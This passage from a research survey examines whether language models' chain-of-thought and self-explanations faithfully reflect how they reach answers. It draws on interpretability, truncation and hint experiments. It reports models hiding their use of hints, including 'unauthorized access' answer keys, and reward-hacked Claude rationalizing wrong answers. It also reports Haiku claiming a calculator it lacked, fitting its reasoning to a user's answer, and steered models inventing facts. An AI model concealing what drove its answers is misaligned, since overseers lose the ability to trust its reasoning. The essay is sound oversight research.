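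If the account is right, Haiku would probably have given the same explanation however it had added the numbers. An outsider who had never seen its activations would also have guessed that it carried the one, just as Nisbett and Wilson's observers guessed what would influence a reader. So even if Haiku had carried the one, its reply would have been true, but it would not have been evidence that Haiku had privileged access to its own computation.

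Queloz and Beckmann (2026), in *A Polyphonic Conception of AI Understanding*, argue that we are used to treating a good explanation as a sign of other abilities because, in people, the same understanding usually supports them all. In a language model, separate mechanisms can do the explaining and the adding. A clear account of carrying therefore shows that the model can describe the method, but not whether it adds that way.

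### A false report, or a justification?

*Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* classes the reply as a failure of completeness, because it leaves out the lookup features, and describes this type of failure as "lossy, not false". But the reply also seems unfaithful, because parts of it describe steps that apparently didn't happen. The first part is roughly right, since Haiku did combine the 6 and the 9. But the graph contains no carry, and it shows a path that adds something near 36 to something near 60, rather than adding 3, 5 and 1.

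Haiku may have carried the one in some part of the computation that the graph missed. Probes have found carries in other models. *Addition in Four Movements* (2025), for example, reports that carries are easy to read from the activations of Llama 3 8B while it adds. But attempts to show that models use this information have mostly failed. *MIB* (2025), a benchmark for interpretability methods, includes a search for a "carry the one" variable in a Llama model. Swapping activations between sums with and without a carry at first suggested that the variable was there, but the test failed completely when the researchers chose the second sum at random. *Modular Arithmetic* (2025) found that Llama 3 8B handles each digit position largely separately, and suggests that other mechanisms deal with carries. These results don't settle what Haiku does, but finding a carry in its activations would not be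 enough to show that its reply was accurate.

A different defence is that Haiku was answering at another level of description. *Whither symbols in the era of advanced neural networks?* (2025) describes David Marr's distinction between the problem a system solves, the steps it takes, and the physical parts that carry them out. Bird flight, for example, can be correctly explained in terms of aerodynamics or of feathers and muscles. The paper argues that an explanation in terms of symbols and rules can still be useful for describing the problem, even if the system solves it by other means. Haiku's reply could then be a good explanation of why 95 is the right answer.

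But carrying is a series of steps. An explanation at Marr's first level would be that 95 is the sum of 36 and 59, or perhaps that the tens make 80, the ones make 15, and 80 + 15 = 95. When asked how it got the answer, Haiku replied with a list of steps, described in the past tense as things it had done.

The defence does work if we read the reply as a justification. *Coherent Without Grounding, Grounded Without Success* (2026) notes that people want different things from an explanation, including a view of the mechanism and a reason to accept the result. A pupil who asks how to get 95 probably wants the column method, and would learn little from hearing that the sum is near 92. The 2025 version of *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* points out that a justification can be sound yet unrelated to the true reasons for a conclusion. Haiku's reply is a fairly harmless example, but it could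 mislead someone who wanted to know where the model's mental arithmetic would fail. The column method works for numbers of any length, whereas a model has to learn to estimate sums for each range of sizes.

### If the model writes out the carrying

Haiku gave its explanation after the answer, so the explanation can't have helped produce the answer. A chain of thought can help, because the model writes it before answering. If a model writes "carry 1" and then uses that written 1 when it adds the tens, the text faithfully describes how it got from one step to the next.

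Zhu, Wang and Sui (2025), in *Chain-of-Thought Tokens are Computer Program Variables*, trained a small model, Qwen-2.5-1.5B, to write out long multiplication, then changed the carries it wrote to see whether its answers would change. When they changed a carry from 2 to 4 as the model multiplied 8,493 by 7, it wrote 59,471, as the altered carry implies, instead of 59,451. In another case, they changed a carry from 0 to 9 as the model multiplied 7,967 by 1. The next digit changed accordingly, but the model still gave 7,967 as the result, apparently by copying the number. Such shortcuts were the most common reason a change had no effect. One calculation can therefore contain some carries that the model uses and others that it ignores, and a reader can't tell which are which from the text.

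In *How Post-Training Influences Verbalized Algorithmic Computation in Language Models*, Dalton (2026) studied Olmo-3-7B-Instruct without giving it special training in written addition. Dalton prevented the model from attending to chosen lines of its reasoning. Blocking the line where it applied a carry was only slightly more disruptive than blocking a random line, perhaps because the previous line already mentioned the carry. Blocking both lines disrupted the fully trained model more than blocking a random pair. This suggests that the model relied on its written carries, although the intervention also disrupted other digits and sometimes stopped the model from finishing.

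Dalton also tried to change the carry inside the model. Probes could read the carry from the activations, but replacing activations with those from a sum with the opposite carry produced the expected answer in none of 64 trials. A more elaborate method succeeded in 12.5% of trials at best. In this model, the written carry was easier to connect to later steps than the internal one.

Even if a model uses every carry it writes, the text doesn't show how it got the 15 in "6 + 9 = 15". The model may have used the same kind of lookup as Haiku.

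### One reply from one model

Lindsey and colleagues say attribution graphs gave them satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and that the cases they published are a biased sample. They call these cases existence proofs, which show that a mechanism occurs but not how common it is. The evidence on addition is somewhat broader, because the plots cover 10,000 sums and a smaller 18-layer model had the same kinds of features.

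Other researchers have since found similar components in Llama 3.1 8B. In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) traced how it answers the same range of sums using the model's own neurons, so their result does not depend on a transcoder. For each possible last digit, they found at least one neuron whose contribution reliably distinguished sums ending in that digit. The neurons for the tens digit were less precise, and Arora and colleagues suggest that they may track the approximate size of the sum. This split between last digit and approximate size is close to the one in Haiku. *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* (2026) examined 28 neurons in one layer that earlier work had linked to addition, and found matching features in three publicly available transcoders. Removing those features' contributions cut accuracy from 94.3% to 30.6%.

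The tracing method has had more mixed results. Goodfire's *Replicating Circuit Tracing for a Simple Known Mechanism* applied it to GPT-2 Small, which had to complete sentences such as "The war lasted from the year 1711 to 17". The paper found features that favoured later years, as expected, but some favoured the same years whatever the starting date. For example, one such feature could promote 62 for a war that began in 1790. The neurons found in an earlier study did take the starting date into account.

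The labels given to features can also be wrong or uninformative. Ameisen and colleagues at first thought one feature detected sums ending in 5, and only the plots of all 10,000 sums showed that it was a lookup for 6 and 9. *LLMs Can Annotate Attribution Graphs* (2026) had a language model label the graphs for about 200 additions. In the examples it shows, the labels included "plus signs" and "year digits", but none mentioned an estimate, a lookup or a carry. The labels still scored well on standard measures of quality. A reader with only those labels would have no reason to doubt that Haiku carried the one.

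The Llama studies support the account of how models add, but they didn't compare it with the models' own explanations. The evidence for that comparison is a single reply from Haiku, which was asked for a brief answer. Researchers would need to test many sums and ask in several ways to find out how often a model gives the schoolbook account and whether it ever mentions an estimate.

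## Shortcuts and early decisions in multi-step reasoning

Haiku added 36 and 59 in one forward pass, so it wrote no intermediate text that could have shown its method. On a longer problem, a model writes out intermediate steps, and a heuristic can influence which step it writes next. In *First Heuristic Then Rational*, Aoki, Kudo and colleagues (2024) looked for such heuristics in GPT-4, GPT-3.5, Google's PaLM2 and Llama2-13B. They found that the models relied on heuristics most at the start of a problem and less as they approached the answer.

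### Judy's mother's apples

In one problem, Peggy has 5 apples, Walter has 2 more than Peggy, Judy's mother has 3 fewer than Peggy, and Judy has 2 more than Walter. The question is how many apples Judy has. The shortest solution has three steps: Peggy has 5, Walter has 5 + 2 = 7, and Judy has 7 + 2 = 9.

After the first step, a model could next calculate how many apples Walter has or how many Judy's mother has, because both sentences mention Peggy. To tell that Walter is the right choice, it has to look ahead to the sentence about Judy. A quicker rule is to prefer sentences that share words with the question, which favours Judy's mother. A model that follows this rule will write that Judy's mother has 5 − 3 = 2 apples. The calculation is correct, but the answer is still two steps away.

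To test whether models follow this rule, the researchers added one irrelevant sentence to each of a set of school maths problems. In the control version, the sentence was about an unrelated person. In the overlap version, it was about a relative of someone in the problem, such as "James's mother". PaLM2 used the irrelevant sentence in 18% of the control problems and 58% of the overlap problems, while GPT-4 used it in 21% and 36%. The researchers also tested whether models prefer sentences near the beginning and avoid sentences with "not", but those effects were mostly weaker. Using the irrelevant sentence often had little effect on accuracy. PaLM2 got 65% of the control problems right and 59% of the overlap problems.

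The main experiment used longer problems built from a template, with five steps each. At each step the researchers tested, the model had a choice between the right sentence and a distractor, both of which mentioned the person it had just dealt with. The distractor also shared a name with the question, or came nearer the beginning. The researchers supplied the correct steps up to that point and recorded which sentence the model used next. They then calculated

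*r* = (times it chose the distractor) / (times it chose the distractor or the right sentence).

A model that chose the distractor 60 times and the right sentence 20 times would score 0.75, and guessing would give 0.5. Scores were typically above 0.5, so the models favored the distractors rather than just confusing them with the right sentences. Scores were highest when the most steps remained and fell as the models got closer to the answer, most clearly in PaLM2 and GPT-4. The researchers left out the last step because the right sentence there shares a name with the question, so the shortcut works.

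Aoki and colleagues suggest that a model can plan only a limited number of steps ahead, and uses shortcuts when the rest of the path is longer than that. This resembles the one-digit lookahead that Baeumel and colleagues found in addition. Baeumel and colleagues also intervened on activations, whereas Aoki and colleagues inferred the limit from the models' choices alone.

The researchers identified the heuristic by counting which sentences the models chose, not by relying on what the models said about their choices. A transcript would show that the model had calculated how many apples the mother had, but not why. The model might have picked that sentence because of the name in it, because of its position, or because it was working through every sentence in order. Only comparing many versions of a problem can distinguish these explanations. Even if every written step is correct, the account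 is incomplete because it leaves out the rule the model used to select the steps.

### Cutting and corrupting the text

In a word problem about apples, a model that has worked out how many Judy's mother has may not yet have worked out Judy's total. On other problems, a model may have an answer before it writes anything, so the written steps may have played no part in producing it.

In *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, Lanham, Chen and colleagues (2023) devised several tests, since adapted by other researchers, of whether a model's answer depends on its written reasoning. In one, they collected an Anthropic model's reasoning on eight sets of multiple-choice questions, cut it off after each sentence, and asked the model to answer from what was left. The full reasoning changed the model's initial answer more than 60% of the time on algebra word problems, but less than 10%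 of the time on three sets of school science questions. This is probably because the model could answer between 82% and 96% of the science questions correctly without reasoning, but only 28% of the algebra problems.

In another test, the researchers put a mistake into the reasoning and let the model continue from there. One question stated that 30% of a population own a television and that 24% of those people own at least four. The model had correctly worked out that 24% of 30% is 7.2%. When the researchers changed the 24% to 20% in its reasoning, the model calculated 6%, which was not one of the options, and picked 4.67%. Its answer clearly depended on the written reasoning. Mistakes changed the answers to algebra problems far more often than the answers to science questions, which agrees with the first test.

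Two further tests checked whether the reasoning helped the model in ways that a reader of the text would miss. Replacing the reasoning with rows of dots gave no improvement over answering immediately, so the additional forward passes were not enough by themselves. (Pfau and colleagues successfully trained models to use dots.) Paraphrasing the reasoning barely affected accuracy, which suggests that the model was using the meaning of the text and not a code hidden in the wording.

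Lanham and colleagues also compared models of different sizes. On seven of the eight sets of questions, reasoning changed the answers of a model with 13 billion parameters (the numbers adjusted during training) more often than it changed the answers of a model with 175 billion. On addition problems, reasoning changed fewer answers when the model was larger and when there were fewer numbers to add. How often reasoning changes an answer therefore seems to depend more on how hard the problem is for the particular model than on the problem's subject.

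*The Last Word Often Wins* (Garcia, 2026) shows that tests that corrupt the text can make the end of a worked solution seem more important to the reasoning than it is. Worked solutions to school maths problems usually end with a line that states the answer, and the small Qwen model Garcia tested was mostly copying that line. When Garcia corrupted the last third of the solutions, the model's accuracy fell by 76 percentage points. After Garcia removed the answer line, the same corruption lowered accuracy by only 4 points.

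Garcia also gave models correct reasoning followed by a wrong final answer. Models with about 7 billion parameters hardly ever gave the right answer, while one with 32 billion followed the wrong answer only about 1% of the time. But when the smaller models wrote their own reasoning, they settled on an answer early in less than 5% of cases. So a model can process a finished solution differently from how it produces one. This problem affects Lanham and colleagues' test less because their model rewrote everything after the mistake, including the final answer.

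Liu, Williams-King and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnosing Pathological Chain-of-Thought in Reasoning Models*, turned the idea of removing the text into a score. Let *p* be the probability the model gives its answer after reasoning, and *q* the probability it gives the same answer when told not to reason. Then

necessity = (log *p* − log *q*) / −(log *p* + log *q*).

If *p* is 0.9 and *q* is 0.1, the score is 0.91, which means the answer depended heavily on the reasoning. If *p* and *q* are equal, the score is 0. A second score uses text of the same length about an unrelated task in place of the reasoning. This separates the effect of the text's content from the effect of giving the model more passes to compute.

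### How early the answer settles

In 2026, several teams applied such methods to reasoning models, which developers train to write long chains of thought. Datta, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models Decide Early and Explain Later*, studied four Qwen3 models and OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B. They stopped the model after every sentence of its reasoning, made it answer, and noted where the answer last changed. For Qwen3-4B, the answer changed in only 32% of cases, and the model wrote an average of 760 more tokens after the last change.

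The 32% is an average over very different tasks. If we ignore brief flips, Qwen3-4B changed its answer on about 1% of requests where it had to pick a software tool, 33% of multiple-choice questions, and 77% of maths problems with a numerical answer. GPT-OSS-20B changed its answer on over 85% of the maths problems. The paper's title is therefore a good description of how these models choose tools but a poor one of how they do maths.

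Datta and colleagues repeated the test on three harder exams, and between 33% and 67% of the reasoning still came after the model last changed its answer. The figure was highest for Humanity's Last Exam, a set of expert-level questions of which the model got only 5% right. On about half of them, its answer never changed. These early answers were probably guesses that its reasoning couldn't improve, since the model can hardly have known them when it got so few right.

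Researchers can use a probe to look for the answer in a model's activations without interrupting the model. In *Reasoning Theater*, Boppana, Ma and colleagues (2026) did this with two larger models, DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-OSS-120B. At each point in the reasoning, they tried to predict the final answer in three ways: with a probe, by making the model answer immediately, and by having another model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, read the text so far. They told Gemini not to solve the question itself and to report when the text didn't yet indicate an answer.

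They call reasoning "performative" when the probe can predict the answer well before the reader can. To measure this, they compared how fast the two became more accurate. Suppose that over the whole text the probe's accuracy rises from 90% to 100%, while the reader's rises from 50% to 100%. The gains are 0.1 and 0.5, so the difference is 0.4. A difference near zero means each stretch of text improves the reader's predictions about as much as the probe's.

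For DeepSeek-R1, the difference was 0.417 on MMLU, a broad test that mostly requires recalling facts, and 0.012 on GPQA-Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions that require several steps. For GPT-OSS, it was 0.435 and 0.227. The difference was smaller on the harder questions for both models, but a good deal of GPT-OSS's reasoning was performative even on those.

In one of the researchers' examples, an MMLU question asked about the meaning of the term "New World Order". The probe predicted DeepSeek-R1's answer with over 90% confidence as soon as the model had read the question. But the model wrote that it needed to "recall" the term, then went through all four options three times. The remark about needing to recall the term makes the model seem more uncertain than it was.

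Boppana and colleagues also compared DeepSeek-R1 with smaller models trained on its outputs. A probe could generally predict MMLU answers from the start of the reasoning more accurately for larger models, although results were similar for three of the middle sizes. This agrees with Lanham and colleagues' results from three years earlier. A stronger successor may not need to write out its reasoning to answer questions that an earlier model could answer only that way.

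Boppana and colleagues' findings on hard questions look different from Datta and colleagues', partly because the two teams measured different things. If a model writes "So it's probably B, but I'll check" and then checks B for 500 tokens, Datta and colleagues would count all 500 as coming after the decision. Boppana and colleagues would not call those tokens performative, because the text already shows which answer the model favours.

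In *Therefore I am. I Think*, Esakkiraja, Akhiyarov and colleagues (2026) report the earliest decisions. They studied whether Qwen3-4B and GLM-Z1-9B would call a tool, such as a weather service, or reply without one. They trained a probe to predict this choice from the activations just before the first token of reasoning. On a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, the probe scored above 0.95 in three of the four combinations of model and benchmark, and above 0.90 in the other. Its prediction before the reasoning matched its prediction at the end more than 80% of the time.

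To test whether these activations affect the decision, the researchers averaged them separately for cases with and without a tool call and took the difference. They added this difference to the model's activations to encourage a tool call, or subtracted it to discourage one. At the strongest setting, this reversed between 11% and 79% of decisions, depending on the model, the benchmark and the direction of the change. A similar intervention based on an unrelated true-or-false task reversed none.

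The altered models often wrote reasons for their new decisions. When a user asked for the song "Baby Shark" and the only available tool set the volume, Qwen3-4B normally replied that it couldn't play music. After the intervention, it reasoned that the correct action was to set the volume to 100. On one benchmark, two other AI models agreed on how to classify 58 cases in which Qwen3-4B had switched to calling a tool. They judged that in 53 of these cases, Qwen3-4B had invented facts, settings or user wishes to support the call. These are clear cases of post-hoc rationalization, since the researchers know that the intervention caused the change.

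The evidence that the original decisions come before the reasoning is less conclusive. Some prompts offered no tools, so a probe could predict many decisions just by detecting what the prompt contained. The researchers also kept up the intervention while the model was writing, so it could have affected the decision at any stage. Esakkiraja and colleagues report results by benchmark, not by difficulty, but whether to call a tool is often obvious from the request. Datta and colleagues found that choices between tools almost never changed, which also suggests that such decisions are easy for these models.

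None of these studies identifies the rule that produces an early answer. An early answer is therefore not evidence of a heuristic, although the model may have used one that doesn't appear in the later text.

### Activations or text?

Some researchers conclude that a model's real reasoning happens in its activations. Wang (2026), in *LLM Reasoning Is Latent, Not the Chain of Thought*, compares three hypotheses: that reasoning happens mainly in the activations, with the text as a partial report; that it happens mainly in the text; and that the form matters little, and models do better simply because they get to do more computation. Wang argues that the first hypothesis should be the default, because information about an answer can appear in the activations before it appears in the text, and because changing the activations can improve a model's reasoning without any written steps. Some models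 are designed to reason without text.

Wang treats a probe's success as evidence only about timing unless researchers also show that the information it detects affects the answer. Several researchers have tried to show this. *Post-Hoc Reasoning in Chain of Thought* (2026) reports that a simple probe could find a model's final answer before the chain of thought began, and that pushing the activations along the probe's direction changed the answer far more than equally large pushes in other directions. *When Reasoning Traces Become Performative* (2026) describes removing the direction that corresponds to the answer instead. In one 32-billion-parameter model, this changed whether the answer was correct in 55% of cases on a logic task.

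The second result is weaker support for Wang's view than it may seem. The effect was strongest in the late layers, but even an answer worked out entirely in writing would have to pass through those layers before the model could output it as a token. The text affects the answer only through activations. The disagreement is better understood as being about how results get from one forward pass to a later one, and whether they need to go through the written text.

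Language models often seem to need written reasoning to solve hard problems. Liu and colleagues chose three puzzles, including date calculation, on which Qwen3-4B got less than 20% right without written reasoning and more than 90% with it. Datta and colleagues found that stopping the same model before it had reasoned at all lowered its accuracy by 15 percentage points on multiple-choice questions and by 60 on numerical problems. We would expect this from the theoretical limit on what a model can compute in a single pass.

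The text can also help a model that didn't write it. Dalton took three versions of Olmo-3 from successive stages of training and gave each the others' written additions. All three were more accurate with text from the final version than with text from the earlier ones. The useful information must have been in the words, because the receiving model had no access to the writer's activations. But some of that information may just have been the answer at the end, as in Garcia's experiments.

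*On Language Drift during RLVR Post-Training* (2026) gives more direct evidence that models use their own text. The researchers gave models increasing portions of their own reasoning and measured the probability of the answer each model had eventually reached. In nearly all the models, this probability rose as the portion grew. If the models had fixed their answers at the start, it should have stayed about the same.

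Kim, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Reasoning in LLMs through Strategic Information Allocation under Uncertainty*, argue that a model's doubts about its reasoning have no effect on what follows unless it writes them down. To test whether written doubt helps, they cut off failed attempts at maths problems at various points and added a phrase such as "Wait, is that correct?" before letting the model continue. The model then corrected about 15% of the attempts, although the phrase contained no information about what was wrong. When they cut off attempts near the end and let the model continue without the phrase, it corrected almost none.

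The experiment shows that a written doubt can change the outcome, but it doesn't rule out the same effect from an unwritten one, which could in principle reach later passes through the stored activations. Wang accepts that the text matters more when a task forces the model to write out its steps. The two sides are closer on hard problems than the title of Wang's paper suggests. They mainly disagree about ordinary questions, which a model can often answer without relying on the text.

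### What the later text may still do

If a probe finds the answer B after 10% of the text and the model eventually answers B, the other 90% may still have mattered. *Beyond the Commitment Boundary* (Scalena, Candussio and colleagues, 2026) comes close to concluding that such later text does nothing. It reports that models often switch abruptly from passing guesses to a stable answer, after which further steps leave that answer's probability unchanged. Stopping at that point shortened the reasoning by up to 55% with a negligible loss of accuracy. This is good evidence that much of the later text was unnecessary on average, but the text could still have affected the answer in a particular case.

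A probe may detect a preference that the model could still abandon. Boppana and colleagues describe DeepSeek-R1 answering a question about the output of a line of Python 3 code. The model at first favoured the answer that would be right in Python 2, and the probe's confidence in that answer rose to 90% as the model went through the options. At step 38, the model wrote about a difference between the two versions, and both its text and the probe's prediction switched to another answer. If the question had been about Python 2, the same check would have confirmed the first answer, and the steps would have seemed to have no effect on the answer.

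Datta and colleagues' measure has the same difficulty, because they can identify the last change of answer only after the model has finished. When an accountant adds up a column twice and gets the same total, the second addition is still useful because it could have exposed a mistake. Kim and colleagues found that when reasoning models went back to check an earlier step without having met any obvious error, the reasoning up to that point was wrong only about a quarter of the time. The other checks changed nothing, but the model could not identify in advance which ones were needed.

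An answer may also have more than one sufficient cause. A model might recall that 17 × 6 is 102 and then calculate it in writing. Removing the calculation would leave the answer unchanged, and so might removing the recalled result if the calculation remained. A test that only removes the text therefore can't show whether the text could produce the answer by itself. To find out, researchers would have to suppress the recalled answer in the activations and leave the text in place.

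Written reasoning might accurately describe how a model got its answer even if the text had no effect on that answer. Lanham and colleagues note that reasoning that comes after the decision can still be faithful. In the television question, for example, a larger model might multiply 24% by 30% within a single forward pass and then write out the same multiplication. Reasoning that does affect the answer can also be an incomplete account. In the apple problems, the model may need every step it writes and still not mention the heuristic it used to choose those steps.

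Researchers therefore can't tell from timing whether an account is faithful. They need to know what caused the answer, and one way is to supply the cause themselves, for example by putting a hint in the prompt.

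## Answers changed by a hint the reasoning does not mention

Researchers add a hint to a prompt so that they know one thing that may have affected the answer. They first ask a model a multiple-choice question without the hint, and it might answer A. Then they ask again with an added sentence such as "A Stanford professor thinks the answer is C". If the model now answers C, the hint probably caused the change, and the researchers check whether the model's reasoning mentions it. Following a suggestion is itself a heuristic, because it lets the model skip most of the question and gives the correct answer whenever the suggestion is right.

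The usual measure is

faithfulness rate = (answers that moved to the hint, with reasoning that acknowledges it) / (answers that moved to the hint).

Suppose a hint changes 200 of a model's 1,000 answers, and the reasoning acknowledges the hint in 50 of those cases. The rate at which the model verbalizes the hint is then 50/200, or 25%. The other 800 questions don't count, because nothing suggests that the hint affected them.

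Turpin and colleagues introduced this design in 2023, in *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think*. They built similar prompts that differed in one biasing feature, such as worked examples in which the right option was always the same letter. The feature changed the answers, but the chains of thought didn't mention it, as the essay *the case for CoT unfaithfulness is overstated* explains. This counts against the simplest picture of a chain of thought, in which the question shapes the reasoning and the reasoning alone determines the answer. This argument depends on the reasoning staying roughly the same with and without the feature, and later experiments cast doubt on that.

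### Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek-R1

In April 2025, Anthropic published a larger test on two reasoning models, its own Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek-R1. The questions came from MMLU and GPQA, and there were six types of hint:

- An opinion, such as a Stanford professor's view of the answer.
- An earlier turn in the conversation, in which the model had supposedly already chosen an option.
- A visual pattern, such as a black square beside the right option in a series of examples.
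- Metadata, in the form of tags around the question that included an answer.
- A piece of code that seemed to come from the grading system and revealed the expected answer.
- A message that began "you have gained unauthorized access to the system", gave the answer, and left it to the model whether to use it.

Averaged over the types of hint, Claude mentioned the hint in 25% of the cases where it had used it, and R1 did so in 39%. For the group of prompts that included the message about unauthorized access, the rates were 41% for Claude and 19% for R1. An overseer would particularly want to know about these cases, but would have missed most of them by relying on the reasoning.

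Chains of thought that omitted the hint were on average substantially longer than those that acknowledged it, so the models were not leaving it out to save space. The models also tended to acknowledge hints less often on harder questions.

A model can change its answer between attempts without any hint, so the researchers had to allow for chance. Suppose 50 answers change after a hint that points to C, of which 40 move to C, 6 to B and 4 to D. The moves to B and D average 5, so about 5 of the 40 moves to C would probably have happened anyway. This correction assumes that chance changes are spread evenly over the options. The assumption is less reasonable when the hint is correct, as some of Anthropic's were, because a model that got a question wrong may get it right the next time without using the hint. When researchers asked Claude Opus 4.1 the questions it had previously got wrong, again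 with no hint, it solved about 31% of them. Had a correct hint been present, some of these answers would have looked like unacknowledged use of it.

Anthropic's researchers then tried to raise the rate at which Claude mentioned the hints it used. They reasoned that a model would be more likely to mention a hint if it relied on its chain of thought to reach answers, so they trained Claude on difficult maths and coding problems and rewarded it for correct answers. The rate at first rose by 63% on MMLU and 41% on GPQA, relative to where it had started, but it levelled off at 28% and 20% despite much more training.

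They also tested reward hacking, in which a model earns reward by exploiting a flaw in the task instead of doing the task as intended. They gave Claude hints that pointed to wrong answers and rewarded it for choosing those answers. It learned to do so on more than 99% of prompts, which is too often to be chance. But in more than half of the test environments, it mentioned the hint less than 2% of the time. It often wrote a justification for the wrong option, and in some cases it argued for the right option and then abruptly switched to the wrong one. The reward depended on the final choice, so training did not reward the model for mentioning how it had made that choice.

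Anthropic acknowledges that the scenarios were contrived and that the questions were not hard enough to require a chain of thought. A model that has to work through a harder task in writing may have to reveal what it relies on.

### The same test in 2026

Young (2026), in *Lie to Me*, gave a similar test to 12 open-weight reasoning models from nine developers. Each model answered 498 questions from MMLU and GPQA, first without a hint and then with each of six types of hint, all pointing to a wrong answer. Depending on the model, an average of 20% to 45% of answers changed to the hinted one. In 10,276 cases, one of the five written hints had apparently changed the answer, and Claude Sonnet 4 judged that the reasoning acknowledged the hint in 69.7% of them. The rate was lowest for ByteDance's Seed-1.6-Flash, at 39.7%, and highest for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale, at 89.9%. Model size made little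 difference.

The type of hint mattered a great deal:

| Hint | Cases where the answer moved to the hint | Share whose reasoning acknowledged it |
|---|---|---|
| The model's supposed earlier answer | 650 | 35.5% |
| A professor's opinion | 2,034 | 53.9% |
| Metadata | 1,531 | 69.9% |
| The grading system's expected answer | 2,829 | 77.7% |
| Unauthorized access to the answer key | 3,232 | 79.4% |

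Young expected the models to mention the metadata and the grading system less often than the professor, but found the opposite. One possible reason is that developers train models to flag rule-breaking, whereas deferring to an expert or to one's own earlier answer is ordinary behaviour that seems to need no comment.

These rates are much higher than Anthropic's. DeepSeek-R1 scored 39% in Anthropic's test and 74.8% in Young's. Young's hints were more explicit. For instance, Young's message about unauthorized access told the model to use the information, while Anthropic's left the choice open. R1 may also have changed between the tests, since Young used it through an online service.

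The choice of judge seems to matter as much as the choice of model. Young also scored the reasoning with a list of key phrases, using a panel of three other models for unclear cases. This raised the overall rate from 69.7% to 82.6%, and the rate for the professor's opinion from 53.9% to 97.3%. The phrase list counts any mention of what the professor said, whereas Sonnet 4 had to decide whether the reasoning depended on it. If a model writes "the professor says C, but I should check" and then argues for C on other grounds, the two methods will disagree. Qwen3.5-27B ranked seventh of the 12 models with one method and first with the other, so the figures are a poor guide to which model to trust, although Young considers the ranking stable across the two methods.

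Judges can disagree even when they have the same instructions. In one test, R1 answered a question about what a doctor should do when a competent 87-year-old patient refuses insulin. Leaked grading code pointed to option B, asking a court to appoint a guardian. R1's reasoning mentioned the code several times, argued that the patient had the right to refuse, and ended by choosing C. Its final answer then chose B and defended it at length without mentioning the code. Claude Opus 4.8 judged that R1 had acknowledged using the hint, and Claude 3 Opus judged that it had not. Over many such transcripts, Claude 3 Opus gives R1 a score close to Anthropic's 39%, and Claude Opus 4.8 gives it a much higher score.

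The transcript also shows why it matters whether a person reads the chain of thought or the final answer, which often contains its own explanation. Using a keyword count, Young found references to the hint in about 87.5% of the chains of thought but only 28.6% of the final answers. For GPT-OSS-120B, the figures were 93% and zero. *Why Models Know But Don't Say* (2026) reports that in 55.4% of 10,506 cases where a hint had changed the answer, the model mentioned the hint in its chain of thought but not in its final answer. In 11.8%, it mentioned the hint in neither.

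Young calls this gap systematic suppression, which is probably too strong as a general description, because a final answer is short and leaves out most of the reasoning before it. But a user who saw only R1's advice about the insulin would have read reasons that had just been considered and rejected in R1's reasoning.

In May 2025, Anthropic reported that Claude Opus 4 used such hints so rarely that the test had become less informative. Newer Claude models follow hints less often than the Claude models in the original study, but they still follow them, as do all the recent GPT and Gemini models that researchers have tested. The GPT-5.6 models are among the most likely to follow a wrong hint, and they rarely mention it, whereas GPT-5 usually mentioned it. Developers now release only summaries of their newest models' reasoning, so the summaries may cause some of these omissions. Across 30 models,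 the reasoning mentioned wrong hints more often than correct ones. This makes it harder to audit a model in normal use, where most of the cues it picks up will be correct.

### Working backwards from 4 to 0.8

A hint experiment can show that a hint changed a model's answer, but not how the model used the hint. Lindsey and colleagues investigated this in Claude 3.5 Haiku using attribution graphs, which had also shown how the model added 36 and 59. They compared the model's written reasoning with the graphs for three calculations.

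In one example, Haiku needed the square root of 0.64. The graph showed it computing the square root of 64, which gives the 8 in 0.8, so its written step was faithful.

Another problem required the cosine of 23,423, which Haiku can't work out without a tool, or at least not directly. Haiku wrote that it had used a calculator, but it had no access to one. The graph showed no sign of a real calculation, so Haiku was apparently guessing. The researchers could not rule out some hidden computation. For example, a model could favour certain digits if it had learned that the cosine of a random number is more likely to be near 1 or −1 than near 0.

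In the last example, Haiku had to find the same cosine and multiply it by 5, but this time the user said they had worked out the answer by hand and got 4. Haiku wrote that the cosine was 0.8 and that multiplying it by 5 gave 4. The graph showed the calculation running the other way. Features for the user's 4 and for the coming multiplication by 5 fed features for dividing by 5. These led to a feature for 4/5 = 0.8, and then to features for writing an 8. (The true cosine is about 0.755 if the number is in radians.)

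To test this explanation, the researchers suppressed the groups of features one at a time. Each time, the features further along the path became less active. Suppressing the features for 4/5 or for writing an 8 made Haiku less likely to write an 8, and suppressing the features for the 4, the 5 or the division moved its answer away from 0.8.

The researchers also changed the number the user suggested. In the cosine problem, Haiku consistently produced reasoning that ended at the new number. To reach 3, for example, it would have to report a cosine of 0.6. In the square-root problem, Haiku sometimes seemed to doubt itself when the user suggested a wrong answer, but it still gave the square root of 64 as 8 and reached the correct result. Changing the suggested number requires no access to the model's activations, so anyone could run this second test on a model whose reasoning they doubted.

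Haiku's account of the cosine is incomplete because it leaves out the user's suggestion, and unfaithful because it presents 0.8 as the cosine's value when Haiku chose that number to fit the user's answer. A user checking their own work would take the 4 as independent confirmation, although Haiku had only repeated their answer.

This is a single, rather artificial example, and the researchers already had a clear idea of what they would find. They also can't explain why Haiku used the suggestion, because attribution graphs don't explain attention.

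### Silence or falsehood

Most hint experiments don't trace the model's internals, and the only evidence against the reasoning is that it doesn't mention the hint. Two researchers at the University of North Carolina think such reasoning may just be incomplete, and they tested this view in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*

They first reproduced the usual result on three small models from the Llama and Gemma families. The hint was a professor's opinion, a metadata tag, or black squares beside the answers. In at least 80% of cases where a hint changed the answer, the chain of thought didn't acknowledge the hint. Their judge missed more than two thirds of real acknowledgements, but their later results held up when they kept only the cases where no words from the hint appeared in the chain of thought.

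They then tested whether the reasoning in these cases affected the answer. When they replaced it with three dots, the answer changed in more than 20% of cases in many settings, and in up to 60% in one. They also trained models to forget individual steps of their reasoning. In the smallest Llama model, this changed the answer in at least half of the cases where the method could be applied. They count reasoning as faithful if the answer changes in either test.

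The tests show that the text affected the answer, but they don't show that it was faithful. Haiku's 0.8 would probably pass the first test, because Haiku multiplied it by 5 to get its answer, but the text still gave a false account of where the 0.8 came from.

Next, they tested whether the models could mention the hint if they had more chances. They had each model answer every question 128 times, and kept the attempts that ended in the hinted answer. If *n* attempts remain and *c* of them acknowledge the hint, the chance that at least one of *k* randomly chosen attempts acknowledges it is

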